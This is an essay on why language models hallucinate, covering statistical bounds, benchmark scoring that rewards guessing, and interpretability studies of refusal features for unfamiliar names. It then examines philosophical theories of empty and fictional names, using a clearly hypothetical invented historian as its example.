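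They derive the bound from a more general link between how often a model writes errors and how often it misjudges whether statements are valid. The judging test is half valid statements and half random errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus small corrections. A model that can't recognise false statements of some kind will therefore also write them. The result also covers errors with other causes, such as DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens and not letters.

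### How much the bound explains

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on n-gram models, simple programs that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. That is half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound allows for that. When they gave extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training data, the models became less calibrated and in some cases hallucinated half as often. These results support the theory, though n-gram models are far simpler than chatbots.

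The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise writes "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it predicts ordinary text very badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can always abstain. Post-training often reduces calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

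A bigger limitation is that the bound doesn't explain invented references, the best-known fabrications. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear in several places, such as CVs, web pages and catalogues, so their singleton rate should be low and there is "no inherent statistical necessity" to invent titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself causes these errors, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't predict how often it happens. The bound would apply better to an obscure court judgment that only one document mentions, as it does to a birthday.

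The bound also doesn't cover questions about what the invented historian Dorothea Wexcombe showed, because the training text contains no such questions. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which nobody can complete truthfully. They expect more hallucination when prompts differ from the training text.

Fiction is another difficulty for Kalai and Vempala's framework, which, as *Innovation* (2026) notes, has no separate notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it could occur in the kind of documents the model is trained on, and as a hallucination otherwise. If those documents include detective novels, it counts as a fact that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, while an original sentence in a new story counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by assuming that the training documents contain only true statements.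 They say they could instead stipulate separately which statements are true, but they would still be taking the distinction between fact and error as given. Kalai and colleagues address fiction in a parenthesis, allowing confident falsehoods "when asked to produce fiction".

### When guessing pays

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Claude said it most commonly stood for the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", traded on the New York Stock Exchange. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave other answers, and all three were wrong.

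Kalai and colleagues think post-training leaves such behaviour in place partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. A model that guesses at 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about ten right by luck and outscore one that abstains.

A one-point penalty for errors, as in AA-Omniscience, makes guessing pay only above 50% confidence, and Kalai and colleagues give the general rule. Let *q* be the model's probability of being right and *t* the confidence that the examiner wants it to have before it answers, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

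q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. (The 2025 version has two, which contradicts its own formula.) Suppose a model is 60% sure that it has the right name for a court case. Answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. At 90% it earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading it should answer both times.

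Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose changing these benchmarks because separate hallucination tests get less attention. They also propose including the scoring rule in each question so that a model can adapt to it.

They tested the proposal on 4,326 short factual questions, using a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives each model's average score without the safeguard and then with it.

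| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | One-point penalty, rule not stated | One-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But when there is a penalty, every model scores better with the safeguard, whether or not the question states the rule. Stating the rule also improves scores without the safeguard, but it doesn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of three or nine points, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

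The experiment shows that the choice of score can decide which method ranks first. It doesn't show that accuracy leaderboards caused the hallucinations, since other incentives could have done so. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and a model can learn this preference without any benchmark.

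*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that the argument that grading rewards guessing is strongest for multiple choice, where even a random guess has a decent chance. With an open question, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. A made-up book title will almost never match the right one, so right-or-wrong grading does very little to reward inventing one. The grading might still encourage a general habit of answering that carries over to these questions. Lenient grading could also contribute, since some benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and it may accept made-up answers.

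Experiments that change the rewards in training provide more direct evidence. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct answers and for admitting uncertainty, but not for wrong answers. The model had rarely abstained before, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of another, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier level. In principle it could have earned full marks by always abstaining, but according to the paper, the easiest way to raise the reward with little change in behaviour is to keep the confident answers and give up the doubtful ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

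### A refusal that familiar names switch off

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Researchers can break these down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular kind of content. They can also strengthen or suppress a feature to see how the output changes.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has a kind of default refusal. When a user asks a question, features that lead to "I don't know" are active unless something inhibits them. Features for known entities inhibit those features when the question mentions a familiar name such as Michael Jordan. With the made-up name "Michael Batkin", the known-entity features stay mostly inactive, and the model declines to answer. The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model can't recall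 the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write.

This mechanism might help explain why invented references often carry the names of prominent researchers, as Zhao and colleagues found, though models are also more likely to predict prominent names in general. It could also apply when the essay writer asks how medieval Lübeck paid for its walls, since the only name in that question is a famous city. If "Lübeck" is enough to switch off the refusal, the model will start an answer and may invent a historian to cite.

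Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They asked a model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature for unknown names responded to the non-existent player "Wilson Brown", the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

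Ferrando and colleagues then asked the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every time, and removing the feature made refusals much rarer. The model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. Overall, strengthening that feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the interventions had weaker effects in the two larger models. Still, the results show that the features help cause refusals. The researchers had found the features in the base model, and they also worked in the chat version, which suggests that post-training taught the model to refuse by using a distinction it already made between known and unknown names.

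These features distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't, not real things from unreal ones. A real but obscure player counts as unknown. Sherlock Holmes would presumably count as known, since a model can recall a lot about him.

### Answering despite the signal

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) uses the work of the philosopher Paul Grice to examine why models still answer if they have a signal for unfamiliar names. Grice held that cooperative speakers try to be informative but assert only what they have grounds for. Someone who isn't sure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can retreat to a vaguer claim and say "Australia" instead of "Victoria".

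Srinivas and colleagues took facts about real people, companies and products and replaced the names with similar-sounding invented ones. They tested Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, so they could count how often samples of the names appeared in it. Real names typically appeared between about a hundred and two thousand times, depending on the type of fact, and invented ones between zero and two times.

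Researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether a name was real or invented. They measured its success by the probability that it ranks a random real name above a random invented one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored above 0.9 for models with more than two billion parameters. Another probe could predict whether the model was about to write something specific or general.

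The models hardly used this information. They mostly named a specific place or company whether the name was real or invented. The larger models also assigned a higher probability to an incorrect specific ending than to correct general ones.

This is less surprising given that the Pythia models have had no post-training. They only continue text, and in real text "was born in" usually comes before a place name. The result shows that pretraining can produce a signal for unfamiliar names without producing caution, but not that the signal has as little effect on current chatbots' answers.

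In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The stronger of the two matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. On average, models leaned towards answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

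The researchers traced the decision whether to answer to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers build up a tendency to answer, and later ones push towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse it. A small classifier that used the activations of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. The activations therefore contained useful information that the models' decisions didn't reflect. The questions were unanswerable for other reasons, such as a missing document, so the same may not hold for invented names.

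### Fiction, falsehood and unfamiliar inventions

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared statements from fiction with statements about unfamiliar inventions. They used 21 models and three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The statements about cities included:

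- a true one, that Surat is in India
- a false one, that Palembang is in the Dominican Republic
- a fictional one, that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean
- a synthetic one, that Norminsk is in Jamoates, where both names are new inventions.

The researchers tested how readily models stop accepting true statements when asked to accept others that aren't true of the real world. In one test, they put 100 fictional or synthetic statements before a true one and asked whether the true one was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction if the model had accepted the true statement without the additions but no longer did with them. The table gives the median retraction rates across models. One synthetic set had letter patterns like those of the true and false statements, and the other had patterns like those of the fictional statements.

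| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, resembling true and false statements | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, resembling fiction | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, only those correct within their story | 17% | 29% |

In the other test, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then retrained it with the fictional or synthetic statements counted as true, and checked how many real truths it no longer classed as true. The rates were far lower, below 2% for cities, below 4% for medicines and below 8% for word meanings. The difference between fictional and synthetic statements was also less consistent.

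The models clearly reacted differently to Bikini Bottom and to Norminsk in the first test, but the difference may come from familiarity rather than fiction. The fictional statements came from well-known works, while the researchers designed the synthetic ones to be unfamiliar. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would also need to test unfamiliar fiction, such as an unpublished novel, and familiar mistakes, such as statements about the planet Vulcan. If the models reacted to Vulcan as they did to Bikini Bottom, familiarity would be the better explanation.

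The study also can't establish whether models represent fiction differently from falsehood. The probe always had to reject false statements, and the researchers never asked a model to accept them as they did with fictional ones. A direct test would train a probe to distinguish fictional statements from false ones, then try it on works and subjects it hadn't seen. The probe's low retraction rates don't settle the question either. They show that a classifier can group fiction with truth while retracting few true statements, which could happen whether or not the model represents the two differently.

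### Inventing for a story and inventing in an answer

None of these experiments compares a requested story with a factual answer. Most also supply the invented name, whereas a model writing a short story or an essay answer may produce the name itself. A feature that responds to an unfamiliar name after the model has written it cannot prevent the name from appearing, but it could still lead the model to add a correction.

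Researchers could put the sentence about Wexcombe in both a story and a factual answer, then compare the activations. The unknown-name features might well be active in both, since the name is equally unfamiliar. That would mean the model had a signal that the name was unfamiliar when it gave the factual answer, but it wouldn't show that the model represented Wexcombe as non-existent. The refusal features might be inactive in both, in the story because nothing calls for a refusal and in the answer because they failed to activate when they should have.

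A probe might still distinguish the two settings, but it could do so just by detecting the word "story" in the prompt. Researchers could rule this out by testing it on unlabelled stories, on factual questions about novels, and on a historical novel whose afterword is accurate, so the probe's output should change there. They would also need to alter the signal that the probe detects. If strengthening the "story" signal during a factual question made the model invent freely, and suppressing it made the model abstain, that would be good evidence that the signal controls whether the model invents. These tests would not settle whether such a state could make a text fiction, because readers see only the words and the setting.

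## What a sentence says when its name has no bearer

Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination requires a false claim, so applying it to a sentence about an invented historian assumes that the sentence is false. Philosophers of language disagree about whether such sentences are false. Some think that most sentences containing a name with no bearer, or referent, are neither true nor false.

The dispute arises from a simple view of names, associated with John Stuart Mill, on which a name just stands for a thing. "Napoleon" stands for Napoleon without describing him as an emperor or as the loser at Waterloo. This view makes it hard to explain how sentences like "Sherlock Holmes does not exist", which philosophers call negative existentials, can be both meaningful and true. If the sentence is true, there is nobody for the name to stand for, so the sentence seems to be about nobody. If the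 name does stand for somebody, then he exists and the sentence is false.

Empty names seem to have meaning. Savage points out in *Four Problems with Empty Names* that the Greeks who worshipped Zeus were wrong about the world, not about the meaning of a word. People also know that "Kypris" is another name for Aphrodite and that "Sherlock Holmes" is not another name for Watson, which would be hard to explain if none of these names meant anything.

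### Objects that do not exist

The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong thought a name can stand for an object that has no being. The young Bertrand Russell believed something similar. *Proper Names and Negative Existentials* (Coniglio, 1980) quotes a passage in which Russell grants being to everything anyone can mention, but existence only to some of it. On either view, "Sherlock Holmes does not exist" is about Holmes, and is true because he is one of the objects that don't exist.

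Coniglio objects to the young Russell's version that nobody has explained what must be added to mere being to produce existence. Meinong's version has a further problem with invented people. Meinong held that an object has the properties that characterise it whether or not it exists, so the golden mountain is golden. On the simplest reading, a non-existent historian who showed that salt paid for Lübeck's walls did show it, and the sentence in which a model invents her is true. Later followers of Meinong avoid this by distinguishing two kinds of property, or two ways of having one, but they then have to explain that distinction too.

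### Names as disguised descriptions

Russell later came to think that belief in unreal objects offends against a "feeling for reality". From 1905 he argued that an ordinary name is short for a definite description, a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". For example, "Homer" might be short for "the author of the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*". He analysed a sentence of the form "The F is G" as

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx),

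which means that something is F, nothing else is F, and that thing is G. To say that the F exists is to assert only the first two parts. If "Sherlock Holmes" is short for "the detective who lived at 221B Baker Street", then "Sherlock Holmes does not exist" means that it is not the case that exactly one such detective lived there. This is true, and nothing in it has to stand for Holmes.

Watson, in *Russell on Definite Descriptions*, explains that "The present King of France is bald" and "The present King of France is not bald" both seem false, since France has no king. Russell answers that the second sentence is ambiguous. It is false if it means that there is exactly one king of France and he isn't bald, but true if it only denies that there is exactly one king of France who is bald.

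The main difficulty with Russell's analysis is choosing which description a name stands for. Coniglio imagines two people who agree that Homer existed, but one means the author of the *Iliad* and the other means the author of the *Odyssey*. On Russell's analysis they have asserted different things, though they seem to agree. And if "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander the Great", discovering that Alexander never had a teacher would prove that Aristotle never existed. The American philosopher John Searle proposed that a name goes with a cluster of descriptions, and that its referent only has to fit enough of them. This handles the Aristotle example but not the cases that Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan raised in the 1970s.

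### Sense without reference

The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a name's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but they have different senses. A name can also have a sense but no reference. This explains how readers of Homer understand a sentence like "Odysseus came ashore at Ithaca fast asleep." They grasp the thought it expresses, but Frege held that this thought is neither true nor false because "Odysseus" refers to nobody.

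By that reasoning, "Sherlock Holmes does not exist" should be neither true nor false, yet it is plainly true. Frege could avoid this result because he thought statements of existence are about concepts. On this view, "There are no unicorns" means that nothing falls under the concept *unicorn*. But to treat "Sherlock Holmes does not exist" the same way, he would need a concept that only Holmes could fall under, which brings back the problem of choosing a description.

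In a text of 1897, Frege took a different view of fiction. He called "William Tell" a mock name, and said that a logician can ignore the mock thoughts in a play, just as a physicist studying thunder can ignore stage thunder. This suits Schiller's play *Don Carlos*, one of his examples, but not the non-existent case *Vlad v Romania*, which prosecutors presented to a court as a real precedent.

### Kripke on coincidence and pretence

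In *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, a 1973 lecture, Kripke defended a view closer to Mill's. He attacked the description theory with two kinds of case. In the first, the person is real but the descriptions are false. Kripke cites a biblical scholar who held that Jonah existed, although the stories about him are substantially false. The name still refers to Jonah because a chain of communication leads back to him. People who knew him used his name, others picked it up from them, and so on down to us.

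In the second kind of case, somebody fits the descriptions but the name doesn't refer to him. Suppose that, by chance, a real detective had done everything Sherlock Holmes does in Conan Doyle's stories, and Doyle had never heard of him. The stories would still not be about him. Publishers rely on this when they print a notice that any resemblance to real people is coincidental. Kripke adds that such a man could not win a libel case just by showing that the story fitted him, though Kripke later heard that English law might be more favorable to the man.

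Kripke explains an author's use of a fictional name by the pretence principle. On this view, a work of fiction is a pretence that its events are really happening, and part of the pretence is that "Sherlock Holmes" is an ordinary name that refers to a man. Doyle was therefore only pretending to refer to someone and to say things about him.

Philosophers call what a sentence expresses a proposition, and Kripke holds that a genuine proposition must be true or false in every possible situation. On his view, "Sherlock Holmes was fond of cricket" fails this requirement because nothing determines who would have to be fond of cricket for it to be true. Charles Darwin might have become a London detective and fought someone like Moriarty, but he wouldn't have been Sherlock Holmes. Many other people might have done the same, and nothing about the name picks out one of them. Kripke concludes that Doyle's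 sentences express only pretended propositions. The sentences are still intelligible because readers know what sort of proposition Doyle was pretending to express.

Kripke denies that empty names count against any theory of reference, because people can pretend that a name has whatever it needs in order to refer. He adds that the account also applies to mistakes, with suitable changes, though he hardly develops the point. Nineteenth-century astronomers who wrote about Vulcan were not pretending. They wrongly thought that the name referred to a planet, and therefore that their sentences expressed propositions about one.

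### The difficulty with "does not exist"

Kripke's view belongs to a family known as direct reference. According to McKinsey (2016), in *Truths Containing Empty Names*, its central thesis is that a name contributes only its referent to the proposition. When there is no referent, the sentence expresses no complete proposition. The best objection is the original puzzle. "Sherlock Holmes does not exist" is true, but a sentence that expresses no complete proposition can hardly be true.

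One reply is that "Sherlock Holmes does not exist" is really about a name, and means "The name 'Sherlock Holmes' has no referent". Kripke agrees that, as things actually are, the two sentences are either both true or both false, but not that they mean the same thing. "Moses might not have existed" is about a man, not a name, because Moses could have existed even if nobody had ever called him Moses. Kripke also thinks that "Sherlock Holmes" can name a fictional character, which does exist, but he doubts that this solves the whole problem.

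Kripke himself suggests that people can reject a supposed proposition without granting that there is one. Nobody knows what would count as a bandersnatch, a creature in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", but anyone can say that, whatever bandersnatches may be, there are none in Dubuque. "Sherlock Holmes does not exist" would be an extreme case of this. The suggestion is a fair description of how people talk, but it doesn't fully explain how a sentence that expresses no proposition can be true, and Kripke admits, "I wish I knew exactly what to say."

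Other philosophers have tried to keep the simple view of names and still give these sentences truth values. In *Empty Names*, Bench-Capon examines David Braun's proposal that a sentence with an empty name expresses a proposition with a gap in it. "Holmes is a detective" is then false, because nothing fills the gap, and "Holmes does not exist" is true. But "Vulcan does not exist" would express the same gappy proposition as "Holmes does not exist", although someone can believe one and doubt the other. Defenders reply that people can believe a single proposition in different ways. Napolano rejects gappy propositions and treats apparent references to fictional things as acts of pretence.

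Negative free logic, a system of rules that Sainsbury discusses, makes every simple sentence false if it contains a name with no bearer. "Holmes exists" is therefore false, and its denial is true. But whether a sentence is true can depend on whether it counts as simple. "Holmes is unmarried" is false if it is simple, and true if it is the denial of "Holmes is married".

### Donnellan's blocks and the case of Jacob Horn

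Donnellan's "Speaking of Nothing" (1974) also identifies a name's referent by the history behind its use. If someone says that Socrates was snub-nosed, Donnellan asks which individual belongs in the correct historical explanation of the remark. If the remark derives from translated dialogues whose author modelled a character on a real man, that man is the referent. Fitting the description associated with a name does not make someone its referent. Donnellan imagines that, by chance, a jolly man with a white beard really does come down chimneys at Christmas to leave presents, and denies that this man would be Santa Claus.

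Sometimes the history of a name's use leads to no one. When it ends in events that rule out identifying any referent, such as someone making up a story, Donnellan calls that ending a block. He proposed that if people have used a name N intending to refer to an individual, "N does not exist" is true if and only if the history of those uses ends in a block. Coniglio points out that the rule has to apply to a particular use of a name. "Mars does not exist" is true if the speaker means the god and false if the speaker means the planet.

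Donnellan's rule only partly answers the original puzzle, because it gives the condition under which the denial is true but not what the denial means. A child can learn that there is no Santa Claus without knowing anything about causal histories. For other sentences, Donnellan agrees with Kripke. *Keith Donnellan on Causal Reference* (Murphy, 2014) reports that Donnellan denied that "Santa Claus will come tonight" expresses a proposition, but accepted as true that, according to the legend, Santa Claus will come tonight.

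Donnellan's example of Jacob Horn is close to a fabricated source. In the 1930s W. F. Horn, of Topeka, Kansas, offered two Pennsylvania newspapers essays based on old manuscripts. The University of Pittsburgh's *Guide to the Horn Papers, 1938-1946* explains that the manuscripts included diaries by Jacob Horn and his son Christopher about their lives as farmers between 1735 and 1779. W. F. Horn claimed to have copied them from decaying originals. According to Time's *The Great Horn Swoggle*, the local historical society set aside $20,000 and worked for nine years to publish the papers in three volumes. One copy reached Julian Boyd, the librarian at Princeton, who called the papers "fabrications" and demanded an inquiry. In 1947 a committee of historians reported that he was right. They were suspicious partly because the transcript was so complete.

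Suppose a reader of those volumes said, "Jacob Horn kept a diary." The history of that remark goes back through the printed books to W. F. Horn's transcript and ends at an invention. That is a block, so "Jacob Horn never existed" is true. The description theory has trouble here because if "Jacob Horn" were short for "the person who wrote these diaries", it would refer to whoever forged them.

A name with no bearer can still have a long, real history of use. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by John Perry, no naming convention can link "Jacob Horn" to a man who doesn't exist, but networks of communication underlie empty names as well as others. Two Pennsylvanians could have argued about Jacob Horn and corrected each other's quotations from the diary attributed to him, and in a good sense they would have been discussing the same supposed man. An invented paper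 can acquire the same sort of history when one author after another copies the reference.

All this assumes that W. F. Horn invented Jacob and not just the diaries. If he had attached forged diaries to a real ancestor named Jacob, the case would be like Jonah's, and readers would have believed falsehoods about a real man.

### Whose history counts?

Bianchi and Bonanini (2014) argue in *Is there room for reference borrowing in Donnellan's historical explanation theory?* that Kripke's and Donnellan's theories, which philosophers often treat as one, rely on different histories. Kripke's theory relies on the history of the name, which each speaker takes over from earlier speakers, while Donnellan's relies on the history of the speaker's thought, because he holds that a name refers to whomever or whatever the speaker has in mind when using it. In one of Donnellan's examples, a student at a party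 meets a man he wrongly takes for the philosopher J. L. Aston-Martin, and later tells friends that someone tripped over Aston-Martin's feet. Donnellan thinks the student is referring to the man at the party. Kripke would say that the student's words still refer to the philosopher, even if the student himself refers to the man at the party.

Donnellan's and Kripke's theories treat the non-existent precedent *R v J* differently. If the prosecutor had *R v JTB* in mind, as she said, Donnellan's theory implies that she referred to that real case under the wrong name. On Kripke's theory, her words, which included the date 2024, did not refer to the real case even if she had it in mind.

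"Jared Cohen", News-USA Today's supposed head of EFF, raises a similar question. If the writer took the name from reports about the founder of Jigsaw, the article probably makes false claims about a real man. If the writer invented the name, its match with a real Jared Cohen is a coincidence, as with the detective Doyle had never heard of.

### What the theories imply about an invented historian

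The table shows how the theories apply to the sentence about Dorothea Wexcombe when a model writes it for an essay, assuming that the name has no bearer. The question of whether a model can take part in a chain of use at all comes later.

| Theory | "Wexcombe showed that salt paid for the walls" | "Wexcombe does not exist" |
|---|---|---|
| Meinong, on the simplest reading | True of a historian who doesn't exist | True |
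| Russell | False, on most choices of description | True, on most choices of description |
| Frege | Neither true nor false | Neither, unless it is about a concept |
| Kripke | Neither: no proposition | True, but he is unsure how |
| Donnellan | Neither: no proposition | True, because of a block |
| Braun's gappy propositions | False | True |
| Negative free logic | False | True |

On Russell's theory, whether the model's sentence is true depends on which description the name stands for. If "Dorothea Wexcombe" is short for "the person who wrote *The Toll-Keepers of Lübeck*", the sentence is false. But if it is short for "the historian who showed that salt paid for Lübeck's walls", and exactly one historian did show this, the sentence is true by luck.

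The historian who misread a shelf mark introduced the name "Dorothea Wexcombe" herself, for whoever wrote the typescript, and that was her dead colleague. Russell and Donnellan could therefore both say that her use of the name refers to the colleague. Kripke could too, since he allows people to introduce a name by a description. Her footnote would then be about a real person under the wrong name, though the book it cites would still not exist. The student who invented Wexcombe to deceive his examiner is in W. F. Horn's position. His use of the name doesn't refer to a real person, because its history goes back only to his own invention.

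### Must a hallucination be false?

If Frege is right, the sentence about Wexcombe is neither true nor false, so Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't count it as a hallucination. Their value "unknown" doesn't fit it well either, since no amount of research would give it a truth value. If Kripke is right, the sentence doesn't express a claim, so the evaluator has nothing to mark. A model would then be hallucinating if it attributed the salt theory to the wrong real historian, but not if it made up a historian. Any definition with that result needs changing, whichever theory of names is correct.

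One possible change is to adopt a theory on which the sentence is false, such as negative free logic. Evaluators can stipulate such a theory, as they stipulate a reference world, but their count of hallucinations would then depend on a disputed rule about names.

If every claim that is not true counts as a hallucination, rather than only claims that are false, some correct answers could count too. On Frege's view, "Dorothea Wexcombe does not exist" may not be true, so a model that correctly told a user there was no such historian could be counted as hallucinating.

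A better solution is to check the claim that there is a book with this title by an author with this name. This claim mentions the names without using them to refer to anyone, so it is false under all the theories. Auditors of bibliographies already work this way when they search catalogues for a title. Kripke's objection to replacing a sentence about a person with one about a name doesn't apply here, because it concerns what might have been true, and an auditor only needs to know whether such a book exists.

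The evaluator must then count what an output presupposes as well as what it asserts. Frege held that someone who says Kepler died in misery presupposes, but does not assert, that "Kepler" refers to something. Similarly, the model's sentence is about salt and walls, and it presupposes that the book exists. A definition that also counts unsupported output avoids the difficulty too, since a sentence about a nonexistent person has no support.

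### The same gap in a story and in an answer

None of these accounts separates fabrication from fiction. If the sentence appeared in a short story, its name would still have no bearer, and Russell, Frege and Kripke would each give the sentence the same truth value, or lack of one, as in the essay answer. For Kripke, the difference is in people's attitudes, since a story's author pretends that the name refers, while someone who makes a mistake believes it does. Those attitudes don't change whether the sentence expresses a proposition, or which one it expresses.

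Savage thinks the difference goes deeper and lies in what the name means. She argues that a name carries information about how it entered the language. An author introduces a fictional name with the stipulation that it doesn't refer, so its meaning makes it empty. Astronomers introduced "Vulcan" to refer to a planet, and the name is empty because the planet did not exist. On her account, "Wexcombe" in the short story and "Wexcombe" introduced by a mistake like the astronomers' are spelled alike but differ in meaning.

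Her proposal fits the intuition that the astronomers' name was supposed to refer and Doyle's never was. It is less clear how the proposal applies to the name the student invented. He stipulated privately that "Dorothea Wexcombe" refers to nobody, but he presented it to his examiner as the name of a scholar. If the private stipulation determines whether the name is fictional, his lie contains a fictional name. If it depends instead on how the author presents the name to other people, a reader can't tell from the name alone whether it is fictional.

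## Whether invented characters and mistaken posits exist in the same way

Most theories of names treat "Sherlock Holmes" as a name that refers to nothing, but fictional realists hold that Holmes exists as a fictional character rather than a detective. On their view, the character is an abstract thing that Arthur Conan Doyle made by writing stories. If they are right, the planet Vulcan might also exist as an abstract thing, one that astronomers made by mistake, and so might a scholar invented by a language model.

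### The case for fictional characters

Realists usually begin with how people talk about fiction. "Holmes is a detective" is easy to explain, because it can be short for "According to the stories, Holmes is a detective". But "Mickey Mouse is a pop culture icon" can't be short for a claim about the Disney stories, since they don't describe him as one. It seems to be a plain truth about the real world, and about Mickey Mouse.

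The philosopher Peter van Inwagen added an argument from logic, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* (2018). Suppose Sancho Panza appears in *Don Quixote* and is the model for some character in every other novel. Then there is a character who, for every novel, either appears in it or is the model for someone who does. It follows that if no character appears in every novel, some character is modelled on another. The reasoning is valid, and the simplest explanation is that "some character" works like "some planet" and picks out things that exist. Opponents can try to rephrase these sentences as claims about authors and their pretences, but the rephrased argument must also be valid.

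On Amie Thomasson's account, the character Sherlock Holmes could not have come into existence without Doyle, and he lasts only as long as some work that features him. She also argues that anyone who accepts that novels exist has no good reason to deny that characters do, because both are the same general kind of thing.

Kripke compares fictional characters to nations. A nation exists because of what people do, although nobody can say exactly which activities it consists of. According to a review of his lectures *Reference and Existence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also distinguishes two ways of describing a character. "Hamlet was melancholy" has an unspoken "in the play", but "Hamlet is a fictional character" does not. Realists about fictional characters therefore don't have to believe in a melancholy abstract object.

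### Gonzago and Moloch

For Kripke, whether a character exists depends on which stories people have actually told. In *Hamlet*, a company of actors performs a play called *The Murder of Gonzago*. Inside Shakespeare's play, Hamlet is a real person and Gonzago is a fictional character. Outside it, Hamlet is a fictional character, but Gonzago isn't even that, because there is no such play as *The Murder of Gonzago* for him to appear in. Kripke calls him a "fictional fictional character". (The example assumes that Gonzago wasn't a real person. Kripke later learned that there was a noble Italian family called Gonzaga, and heard that one of them may have been murdered.)

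His other example is Moloch, the god to whom some Israelites sacrificed their children in the usual translations of the Bible. The scholar Otto Eissfeldt argued in 1935 that "Moloch" was a word for a type of sacrifice, not the name of a god, and that translators should have written "as a Moloch" rather than "to Moloch". Kripke once told the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that, on this theory, there was no such god. He meant that no pagan religion had a god called Moloch, but Frankfurt took him to mean that pagan gods aren't real, and replied that this was obvious.

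The word "god" has two senses here. In Frankfurt's sense, neither Jupiter nor Moloch exists. In the sense in which a schoolchild can list the Greek gods, Jupiter exists as a god of Roman myth, but if Eissfeldt was right, there was no mythical god called Moloch. Kripke limits this claim to the use of "Moloch" in the first five books of the Bible, because later religious writers probably did use the name for a mythical god.

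In *Fictional Names Revisited*, Raatikainen doubts that either example supports realism. Aladdin, the Grand Inquisitor in *The Brothers Karamazov* and Petruchio in *The Taming of the Shrew* all belong to stories within stories. Kripke's rule seems to imply that Petruchio doesn't exist but the drunken tinker who watches him on stage does. Kripke could reply that Shakespeare really wrote the play about Petruchio. But Shakespeare also wrote some of the lines of *The Murder of Gonzago*, so this is only a difference of degree.

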